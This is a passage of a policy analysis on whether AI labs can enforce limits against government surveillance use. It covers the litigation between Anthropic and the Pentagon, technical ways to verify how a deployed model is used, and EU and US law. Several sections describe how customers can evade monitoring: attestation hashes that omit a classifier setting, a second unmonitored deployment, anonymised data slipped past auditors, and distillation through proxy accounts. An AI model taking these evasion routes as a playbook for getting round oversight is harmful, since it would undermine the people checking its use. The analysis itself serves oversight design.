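Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law referred to deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because it is listed after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress hadn't meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the supplier that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. CCIA, a technology trade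 group that had supported Anthropic in court, also thinks the ruling could let the government coerce suppliers. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

Henderson's reading seems better, although the majority had reasonable support in the text. The 2018 law says "any person" where section 3252 says "an adversary". But the majority's definitions could cover almost any supplier that can enforce a restriction in its licence. They fit OpenAI's control of its safety stack at least as well as Anthropic's training of Claude, so they would let the secretary choose which supplier to punish.

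The two courts' readings of the laws are compatible, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. They disagree about motive, perhaps partly because only Lin had to rule on bans that went beyond the Pentagon's own systems. Anthropic's refusal to accept a required clause is a plausible reason for removing Claude from those systems. It doesn't explain why the agency that regulates housing finance had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the Army couldn't use it for bookkeeping.

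On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

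### What neither court decided

Nobody in either case claimed that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, so neither court had to decide what would follow if it did. Lin protected Anthropic from punishment for defending its limits, but she also said that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. It can therefore obey her judgment and still buy a model with no such limits. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that insists on limits, but it didn't hold that the Pentagon may ignore limits in a contract it has signed, so OpenAI's surveillance clause may be legally binding.

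To enforce such a clause in court, a lab would need evidence of a breach, which would probably be classified. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that courts should leave both sides of a defence contract dispute where they were, because resolving it would have exposed state secrets. Even in ordinary contract cases, courts mostly award money against the federal government and seldom order it to change what it is doing. Money would be a poor remedy here because the people harmed would be those under surveillance, who aren't parties to the contract.

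Anthropic would have faced the further difficulty that it supplied Claude through a contractor, so a claim for breach might have been against that business partner rather than the Pentagon.

A lab could instead enforce its limits by ending its contract, as OpenAI says it could do after a breach. Anthropic's experience shows that leaving can risk lost revenue and legal action. The company estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out, and Hegseth had already raised the possibility of forcing it to keep supplying Claude. While the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, a lab that blocks a use the Pentagon considers lawful also risks the designation Anthropic received.

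### Replacing Claude

In early March the Pentagon ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. They seem to have missed that deadline. On September 11, officials were still preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

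By October 13, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar is in a position to know, because Palantir had built Claude into Maven, the military intelligence system that grew out of the drone-video project Google left in 2019. But he also has a commercial interest in telling the Pentagon that its systems kept working. If he is right, the military went on using Claude for roughly seven months after Trump ordered agencies to drop it.

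A supplier has some power over a government customer while its model is hard to remove, but in this case that power lasted only until rivals' models were ready. OpenAI, Google and xAI all wanted the work, and none is known to have insisted on Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic had more bargaining power when it offered something its rivals couldn't. In April, a month after the designation, it announced Mythos, a model it made available for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in the court record, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around the same time. Lin took this as evidence that the government didn't believe Anthropic would sabotage its own software. It also suggests that officials will deal with a supplier they have publicly denounced if they want its newest model badly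 enough. The best time for a lab to ask for limits on surveillance would be when officials want a model that much.

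## How could a lab verify where its model's capability ends up?

A lab can check roughly who its customers are, and it can increasingly get proof of which software is running its model on somebody else's computer. It has no good way to find out where a customer's data came from or what happens to the model's answers. Those facts usually determine whether summarizing a phone call is surveillance.

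No method covers all four things a lab might want to prove: who the customer is, which model and safeguards are running, what the customer asks, and what the customer does with the answers.

| Method | What it can help prove | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Who the customer is | In use for some customers |
| Duties passed on to resellers | Who the customer is; sometimes what it asks | In use |
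| Remote attestation (proof from the hardware) | Which model and safeguards are running | On sale, mainly to protect customers' privacy |
| Classifiers inside the customer's network | What the customer asks | In use, but the lab may not see the results |
| Sealed logs, with a right to audit them | What the customer asked | Proposed; researchers have tested parts |
| Cleared staff on site | A little of what the customer asks and does | In use at the Pentagon |
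| Tests of a model's origin | Whether another model derives from the lab's | Research |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling a model in use, 15 of which rest on technology that large providers already run. It rates 13 as adequate against a user with few resources. Against a government that operates the model itself, it rates none as adequate and 17 as inadequate, mostly because such a government doesn't have to go through the provider's systems. These ratings are one academic's judgements (a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five), but the main reason for the low ratings is hard to dispute.

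### Who the customer is

Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number (Anthropic, *Identity verification on Claude*). In 2025, OpenAI introduced a similar check for organisations, which requires an ID from a country where it offers its API (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests vetting people who want access to dual-use models the way banks vet their customers, which can include reviewing past transactions.

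An identity check shows who somebody is but not what they plan to do. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform could presumably have passed one with a genuine passport.

Identity checks also struggle with middlemen. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the labs went through proxy services that resell it from networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. A police force could buy access from the same kind of service. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.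 This evidence was about how the accounts behaved, and much of it came only after millions of exchanges.

A lab can at least write duties into its contract with an authorised reseller. Google resells Claude through its cloud, and Ansari found that Google's documentation sets a 60-day monitoring tier for the strongest Claude models in dual-use contexts, compared with the standard 90 days. Such records allow someone to investigate after a tip-off, but they help Anthropic only if Google checks them or shares what it finds. Google's cloud can also log full requests to these models, but the log goes to a database the customer owns, so it is of little use against a customer with something to hide.

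### Which software is running

When a model runs on the customer's computers, a lab can use confidential computing. This means running the model in an enclave, a protected part of the machine whose memory even the machine's administrators can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, lists among its uses putting a model on a customer's premises without handing over the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement that works roughly like this:

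1. The lab encrypts the weights and approves a software package to run them. The package could include classifiers and logging.
2. When the customer's machine starts, its processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The processor signs the hash with a key that traces back to a secret its manufacturer built in. The AI chips produce a similar signed report about themselves.
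4. A key-release service checks the signatures and compares the hash with the approved one. This checking from a distance is remote attestation.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the decryption key into the enclave, and the model can run.

A customer who removes the classifier changes the hash and gets no key. With Claude Gov, by contrast, Anthropic has to rely on what the customer says happens after delivery.

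Confidential computing no longer has to slow a model down much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same eight-chip machine with the protection on and off. It slowed well-configured systems by 1 to 3%, and systems with standard software by 30 to 40%. Much of that gap comes from the commands the main processor sends to the AI chips. The protection adds about 12 microseconds to each command, and a model may need nearly 200 of them for every step of its answer. In a synthetic test, bundling the commands cut the protected system's running time from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing firm, so they have an interest in reporting low numbers, but they explain the causes of the slowdown in enough detail for others to check.

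Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger slowdown on a single older chip. Output speed fell by 15% for a small model and 17% for a larger one. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the loss by the slower speed.) The wait for the first word grew by 22% and 28%. For the agency with a million daily calls, even a 40% loss of speed would add only about $70 to the $105 a day it spends on reading transcripts.

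*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls running large models entirely inside enclaves impractical because of memory limits and slow speeds. That looks out of date for the newest hardware, since Asad and Grunseid tested a model with 229 billion parameters. A mathematical proof can also show which model produced an answer, without a trusted chip, but according to Ansari this is still orders of magnitude too slow for large models.

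Neither speed study tested whether the protection holds against an attacker. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, goes through the weaknesses, and several matter a great deal when the customer is a spy agency:

- The hash may leave something out. A security audit of WhatsApp's private AI system stressed this as a source of vulnerabilities. If the setting that turns off a classifier isn't part of the hash, the proof looks the same with the classifier off.
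- The agency has the machine in its own building. NVIDIA says its protection doesn't cover physical attacks, or side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing.
- A few chip companies control the keys behind the signatures. Anyone who can use those keys can fake a report, and a government may be able to put pressure on a company based in its own country.
- The proof covers one deployment. The agency can start a second one on the same machine with no monitoring at all.

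The second, unmonitored deployment is a much worse problem for Gloria Z's treaty inspectors, who want to account for all AI use, than for a lab guarding its own model, because that deployment wouldn't get the key to the lab's weights. The agency could still run an open model there. That wouldn't breach the lab's terms, but it would be no better for the people whose calls the agency reads.

### What the customer asks

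Much of the demand for confidential computing comes from customers who want to hide their data from suppliers. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service designed so that nobody involved in running the model, including Cohere, can read the customer's prompts. Microsoft runs a service with a public policy listing the approved model and software versions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* forecasts, with about 70% confidence, that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private services by mid-2027. A lab with such a service could know exactly which software was running without knowing anything about what customers were asking it.

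Gloria Z proposes putting the monitoring inside the enclave as well. A classifier would screen every request, and a second private system would judge the ones it flagged. An outsider could confirm from the attestation that these checks were in place without reading anyone's messages. Gloria Z suggests that outsiders could also use this method to verify that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance. That is too optimistic, because attestation can prove that a classifier ran but not that it correctly identified surveillance.

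Human auditors could look for what the classifier missed if they had a log the agency couldn't edit. The software would compute a hash of every request and answer and regularly send the hashes to an independent body. The hashes wouldn't reveal the requests or answers, but they would let auditors detect any later change to them. The auditors would pick entries at random, and the agency would have to produce originals that matched the hashes. They could also rerun some requests to check that the recorded model gave the recorded answers. Auditors of outsourced computing have long used this commit-and-sample method. Gloria Z notes that researchers have tried such schemes on small models but still need to test them on leading ones.

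*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a related certificate, which would tie each answer to the prompt, the model and the model's score on a particular safety test. A customer could then show that it had used the model that passed the test. Like the other certificates, this one would not show why the customer wanted the answer.

### Whether another model inherited the capability

A lab may also suspect that somebody has copied its model, fine-tuned it against the licence, or trained another model on its answers. Tests of a model's origin try to settle this by comparing behaviour. *TokenPrint*, for example, works like this:

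1. The tester puts the same 250 factual questions to both models.
2. For each question, the tester records the words or word fragments that each model considers likeliest to come next.
3. The tester divides the number of fragments on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of ten that share six have 14 different fragments between them, so they score 6/14, or 0.43.
4. The tester compares the scores with those of models whose family history is known.

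*TokenPrint* (2026) presents the result as evidence that models are related, but warns that outputs can't reliably show which model came from which. Further training can also disguise a copy. *Stemma* (2026) tries to address this by sorting each model's answers into a fixed set of choices, so that changes in wording matter less. It reports more consistent results than earlier methods.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two errors a test can make. It may miss a heavily modified copy that no longer resembles its parent, or it may flag an independent model that happens to resemble the lab's. Asking more questions reduces the first error, and requiring stronger evidence reduces the second. A lab that screened 2,000 unrelated models with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 20 as copies. The method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic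 Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact probabilities for false positives and can also link a piece of text to a model or its descendants. In principle, a lab could use it to test whether a leaked batch of surveillance reports came from its model or a descendant.

These tests are better suited to settling licence disputes than to detecting surveillance. The tester generally has to question the suspect model or obtain its output, and a secret police force won't allow either. Even a perfect match would show only that the model came from the lab.

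Models trained on another model's answers are even harder to trace, because their developers never use the original model's weights. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million of the exchanges in its distillation report to Moonshot, which later released Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of Kimi's skill came from Claude. If some of it did, agencies that Anthropic would never accept as customers now have access to part of Claude's capability.

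### An air-gapped copy and citizens' calls

Suppose a lab supplies a model to an intelligence agency's air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, and wants proof that the agency never uses it on citizens' data. Hardware close to what this would require is already on the market. Google Cloud offers Gemini on customers' premises through a platform that has an air-gapped version, and NVIDIA has announced that Gemini can run on premises with encrypted prompts.

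The lab's best plan would probably combine most of these methods. It would encrypt the weights and approve one software package with a built-in classifier and sealed log. An independent body with security clearance, such as an inspector general, would run the key-release service inside the network and issue keys that expire every month. That body would also collect the log's hashes and read a random sample of the original requests. The lab would see no classified calls, only a monthly statement of whether the body had found a violation.

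Sampling is surprisingly cheap. If a share *p* of the requests concern citizens and the auditors read *n* at random, their chance of drawing at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agency slips 1,000 citizens' calls into each day's million, *p* is 0.1%, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditors can spread the sample over a month. At 250 words a minute, reading it takes 90 hours, or about half of one person's working month.

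The calculation assumes that an auditor can recognise a citizen's call. If only one in ten of these calls is recognisable, the auditors need 30,000 transcripts and 900 hours. If the agency removes the phone numbers and labels the calls as foreign, the auditors may never recognise one, since a conversation about a car reads much the same wherever the speakers live.

The largest gap in the plan is therefore verifying where the data came from. The lab could ask for interception equipment that attaches a signed record of the source line to each recording, and program its software to reject recordings without one. But the agency also runs the interception equipment. Citizens also talk to people on foreign lines. And a file bought from a data broker may have passed through several companies that kept no record of its origin.

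The later use of a summary is almost as hard to prove. Suppose the model summarises a foreign businessman's call, which the contract allows, and the summary mentions his cousin in Ohio. A year later, an officer searches the stored summaries for people in Ohio and opens a file on the cousin. Every request to the model was permitted, so the log contains no violation. The officer surveilled the cousin through an ordinary database, using text that had to leave the enclave to be useful to the agency.

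The lab would also be trying to prove that its chips were not used for surveillance, which requires a record of everything they did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue receipts for their work, so that an inspector can add up the receipts and compare the total with what the chips could have done. This works better for finding huge training runs than for finding surveillance. Gloria Z worries about an operator hiding 1% of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, and a surveillance job that costs $105 a day at list prices would easily fit into that 1%.

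### What arms inspectors can see

Governments face a similar problem when they let companies sell weapons abroad. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks foreign buyers before and after delivery. In the 2025 fiscal year it began checks on more than 390 export authorisations or applications in 82 countries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate (55 cases). In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm that the foreign party had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they couldn't confirm that the party existed.

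This shows that checks on the ground turn up problems that paperwork misses. It doesn't mean that a quarter of American arms exports go astray, because officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help pick cases, and an unfavourable result may reflect a buyer's bad reputation or poor storage.

In the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme, officials inspect items such as night-vision devices and use seals, as shown in photographs from GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. An inspector can count the devices in a storeroom and check for broken seals, so a device that a soldier has sold will be missing from the count. The same inspection would not detect that an officer had copied a summary of a phone call, because the original is still there and the copy has no seal.

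GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) divides the rules for foreign buyers into three kinds, covering what they use the equipment for, whom they transfer it to, and how they secure it. Encrypted weights and remote attestation could give a lab reasonable evidence about transfer and security, much as seals do for arms inspectors. Purpose is hard for both labs and inspectors to verify, because finding a pair of night-vision goggles in storage, for example, doesn't show whom soldiers used them to watch.

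Inspections also achieve little if nobody follows them up. By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations, but the State Department had reported only three to Congress since 2019. GAO found that the department couldn't show it had decided whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting. More effort does help. The Intercept (2025) reports that compliance in Ukraine improved markedly after the US expanded its inspections and hired more staff.

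Labs could usefully copy how Blue Lantern treats refusals. An agency that won't let auditors see the sampled requests would fail the check, even if nobody could prove what it was hiding, and the lab could let the next month's key expire. But the agency would first have to agree to expiring keys, and the Pentagon's reaction to the suspicion that Anthropic could switch off Claude suggests that it wouldn't.

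### OpenAI's claim to "independently verify" its limits

OpenAI says its arrangement with the Pentagon will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, including the one against mass domestic surveillance. It has much better evidence for some parts of this claim than for others.

OpenAI has strong evidence about the software because it runs the model and the safety stack itself, in the cloud. It doesn't need attestation to know which version is answering or whether the classifiers are on. It also knows that its customer is the Pentagon, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon and isn't supposed to use the service. To check that, OpenAI would need to know which office each user works for, and it hasn't explained whether it does.

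The classifiers give OpenAI some evidence about requests. When it announced the deal, OpenAI gave no error rates and didn't explain whether its staff may read a flagged request or see only that the system flagged it. A classifier might well catch an order to compile dossiers on named Americans, but it would have far more trouble with call transcripts that don't identify the callers.

OpenAI depends on its cleared staff to find out what happens to the model's answers. They may learn a lot about the projects they work on but nothing about the others. Engineers sent to help a customer are also in an awkward position if they have to inspect it. GAO found a similar conflict in firearms exports, where a US official might introduce a distributor to customers and later have to conduct a check that could restrict that distributor's trade. OpenAI's safety researchers are probably better placed to object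 than its engineers, but the Pentagon could presumably limit what either group sees.

In its explanation, OpenAI claims less than the word "verify" implies. One of its reasons for believing that the Pentagon can't use its models for autonomous weapons is cloud-only deployment, since such weapons would need a model on the device. For mass surveillance, it lists the safety stack, the contract, the law and its staff, but not cloud-only deployment. That omission makes sense, because an agency would want to run mass surveillance in a data centre.

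OpenAI can therefore verify which safeguards are running and may detect some violations. But nothing it has published shows that it could verify the absence of domestic surveillance, which depends on whose data the Pentagon is using and why. A fairly simple test could make the claim easier to assess. Cleared outsiders could plant a few hundred invented requests to track Americans among the system's ordinary work, some blatant and some with names and places removed. OpenAI could ask the Pentagon for permission to publish the share that its classifiers and staff caught.

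## Do legal bans on surveillance uses avoid the problem?

Legal bans avoid part of the problem because a regulator can order a company or a police force to hand over records and punish it for refusing, whereas OpenAI would need the Pentagon's permission to publish a test of its safeguards. But someone still has to find the forbidden use, and the European Union's law banning some uses exempts spy agencies, which have the most to gain from monitoring a million calls.

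### Two sets of rules in one law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others it classes as "high-risk", including many in policing. It also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that the provider of a model and the provider of a system built on it can be different companies, each with its own duties. If a European police force bought a tool like the one that sorts tips for DHS, the lab would be responsible for the model, the software company for the tool, and the police, as the deployer, for how they used it.

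The duties for models began to apply on August 2, 2025. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists an annex under which a lab must give technical documentation to companies that build on its model. According to the European Commission, a lab whose model poses a "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

A lab could reasonably argue that cheap reading of other people's messages isn't a systemic risk. Surveillance seems to fit the part of the definition that mentions harm to fundamental rights, but the risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The operators of the protest-monitoring tool apparently managed with Llama 3.1 8B.

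### The bans closest to surveillance

The bans are in Article 5 of the Act. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Other laws, such as the EU's privacy rules, may still forbid what is in the last column.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What falls outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Face scraping | Building or expanding a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV | Databases built from other sources, such as police photographs |
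| Social scoring | Rating people over time on their behaviour or predicted traits, if they then suffer disproportionate treatment, or harm in an unrelated part of life | Scores that have no such consequence |
| Biometric sorting | Inferring someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from data such as a face | Inferring the same things from names or messages; some police sorting of biometric data |
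| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend solely from a profile or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Live identification | Police use of systems that recognise people at a distance, in real time, in public places | Three exceptions; searches of recorded footage |

The exceptions allow police to use live identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow such use, and the police must first assess its effect on fundamental rights. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

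For police work, this is much better than a consent rule. A lab could ask police customers for a warrant, but it couldn't give a judge the power to refuse one. But the ban applies only to using live identification, so a company can sell the system to the police without breaking it.

The bans do very little about the million daily calls, because none of them covers transcribing, translating or summarising a conversation. The ban on social scoring comes closest. If officials ranked callers by loyalty and refused housing to those at the bottom, the ranking would probably be illegal. A lab would see only the requests that produced the scores, but a court could order the housing office to hand over its files.

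### A ban that reaches the supplier

A newer ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. It shows how lawmakers can hold the maker of a general-purpose product responsible for a harmful use. The ban starts on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

A supplier breaks this rule if it intends its system to make such images. It can also break the rule unintentionally, if the system's capabilities make the images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier hasn't built in adequate safeguards. The maker of an image generator therefore can't defend itself by saying it sells the product for advertising.

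Lawmakers could plausibly extend this approach to models that name strangers in photographs, since a lab can train a model to refuse, but they couldn't sensibly extend it to models that summarise intercepted phone calls. Every competent language model can foreseeably be used for that, and no known safeguard reliably distinguishes it from summarising a customer complaint, so the rule would either ban all such models or have no effect.

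### Who answers when a general model changes jobs

Suppose a software company takes an AI assistant that a lab sells for office work and markets it to European police for profiling suspects. Profiling in a criminal investigation is generally a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's text of Article 25, the software company has changed the assistant's intended purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that go with that role. The lab stops being the provider of that system, but it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing.

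The lab can avoid this duty if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives the lab a good reason to write the prohibition, even if it never enforces it, and much less reason to check whether anyone obeys. If the software company builds a high-risk system anyway, it gets no help finding the assistant's weaknesses, which is bad for the suspects it profiles.

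Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of the model inside it, covering the information and access the provider needs. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The opt-out doesn't mention this paragraph, so a lab that knowingly sells a model for a police product probably can't use its public terms to avoid the agreement. The outcome is less clear if the lab never agreed to the sale.

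Much therefore depends on the "intended purpose", which the Act takes from the supplier's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that this purpose can be harder to identify for general-purpose systems. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* asks what would happen if OpenAI forbade customers to screen CVs with ChatGPT but made exceptions for a few valuable clients. Would all of ChatGPT become high-risk, or only the version those clients use? OpenAI's rule that police need its approval raises the same question, because once OpenAI has approved one police force, it can less easily claim that police work isn't one of the product's purposes.

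### The exemption, the delay and enforcement so far

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, and this exemption covers private contractors as well as governments. An intelligence agency could therefore rank callers by loyalty without breaking the Act's ban on social scoring. If the agency let the police use the same system to search for burglars, the Act should apply, because the system would no longer be used exclusively for national security. According to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security in practice, and the exemption conflicts with earlier European case law. A future ruling might resolve that conflict.

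Most of the rules for police haven't taken effect yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products begin on August 2, 2028. Article 25 will have little practical effect on the company with the profiling tool until the company's high-risk duties begin.

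Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5's original bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and that regulators have to assess each case on its facts. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Modulos, which sells compliance software. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under the surveillance bans so far. That could mean companies are obeying or that nobody has looked very hard, but it is too early to tell. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

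Enforcement of an older law gives some idea of what to expect. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-search company, €30.5 million under EU privacy law for building its database from scraped photographs. Clearview replied that it had no business in the Netherlands or the EU and called the fine unenforceable. Regulators could at least establish what Clearview had done, because it had one product and openly advertised it.

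### Export controls

The AI Act mainly governs systems sold or used in the EU, so it does little about a European company that sells surveillance software only to a foreign government. Export controls are meant to cover such sales. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires licences to export listed goods, software and technology, including equipment for intercepting mobile phones. It also defines "cyber-surveillance items" as dual-use products "specially designed" to watch people covertly by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

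That describes the agency's whole system fairly well, but not the model inside it. In its 2024 guidelines, the Commission interprets "specially designed" as designed mainly for covert surveillance, which a general-purpose model is not. The regulation's preamble also treats purely commercial tools, such as those for billing or customer satisfaction, as generally harmless, and a lab could point to its call-centre customers to argue that its model belongs in that category.

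A catch-all rule covers cyber-surveillance items that aren't on the list, depending on their intended use. The exporter needs a licence if the authorities inform it that a product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter discovers such a plan through its own checks, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

But the catch-all applies only to cyber-surveillance items, which have to be "specially designed" for surveillance. It doesn't cover a general-purpose model, even if the exporter knows exactly what the buyer intends. Member states can separately restrict other unlisted dual-use products on human rights grounds, but each government has to decide to do so.

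The rule works better for products built on a model. If a European company had developed Lakana 360 and shipped it to Mali, the company would almost certainly have needed to involve the authorities once it knew how the intelligence service planned to use it. The real developer was probably in Bamako, in which case there was no finished surveillance product to stop at a border. It is also doubtful whether selling access to a model through an API counts as exporting it.

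### Bills in the US Congress

On March 17, 2026, eight days after Anthropic sued the Pentagon, U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a much more direct rule, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", so the Department couldn't avoid it by buying the data from a broker.

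The bill's limits on surveillance are stronger than the clause OpenAI negotiated. They protect tourists and foreign students, and they apply even if the surveillance is neither deliberate nor on a mass scale. An officer who asked a model to name everyone who regularly visits a mosque in Ohio would presumably need a reason for each person. The defence secretary can waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons but not those on surveillance.

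The bill also has gaps. It doesn't define "individualized, articulable legal basis", set a penalty, or require reports on surveillance. A second sentence bans AI monitoring aimed "solely" at constitutionally protected activities, so an officer might avoid the ban by naming another purpose. The bill binds only the Defense Department, which includes the NSA but not the FBI or DHS. Deportation officers at DHS already use general-purpose models.

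The Pentagon says its guidelines already prohibit AI mass surveillance, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. If so, the proposed ban should change little about what the Pentagon may do now. It would be harder to undo, though, because a defence secretary can rewrite guidelines but only Congress can repeal a statute.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a similar bill on June 2. It lists "homeland-facing surveillance or monitoring" among the high-consequence uses of AI. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, senior officials would have to approve such uses and Congress would have to be notified. Notification would make such uses easier to find, at least if officials classified their own projects honestly.

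Both bills went to committee. Slotkin told NOTUS in June that she expected hers to become part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee later listed "prohibited uses" of AI in a summary of the rules its version would write into law, but that entry doesn't specify the uses. A vote to open debate on the Senate's defence bill failed on July 14, with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only its committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military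 Use of AI*.

Other measures deal with different agencies or ask only for information:

- In September, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).
- A Senate bill from April would require a report on the use of AI with foreign-intelligence intercepts from which agencies haven't yet removed Americans' details. FastDemocracy's *A bill to require a report on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as in committee.
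- The 2027 intelligence bill contains transparency measures for spy agencies' use of AI and has passed in committee, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

Congress did pass one measure, in its December 2025 defence act, that requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate their AI systems, including whether the systems are lawful (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*). This could produce the records an investigator needs, although the agencies would be assessing themselves.

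### The officer and the mosque

If Slotkin's ban were in force when the officer searched for the mosque's visitors, it would apply whichever model the officer used, including an open one on the Pentagon's own computers. The greatest advantage of a law over a lab's promise is that the Pentagon couldn't escape the law by changing suppliers. An inspector general could also demand the search logs and the data broker's invoice to trace where the data came from, which a lab has no good way to do. Congress could add penalties for the officer, whom a lab can't punish.

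But somebody would first have to suspect that the search had happened, and the people on the list probably wouldn't know about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups couldn't sue because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. Worshippers who feared they were on the list could easily fail for the same reason. A whistleblower or an inspector would have to find the evidence for them, much as journalists did for Microsoft.

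The officer's search is also only hypothetically illegal under this ban. For now, the Pentagon maintains that it can lawfully buy the location data, and the D.C. Circuit has let it exclude a supplier that insisted on a stricter limit than the law requires. The AI Act would not cover a European intelligence agency running the same search purely for national security.

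## Is a promise worth keeping if it cannot be fully enforced?

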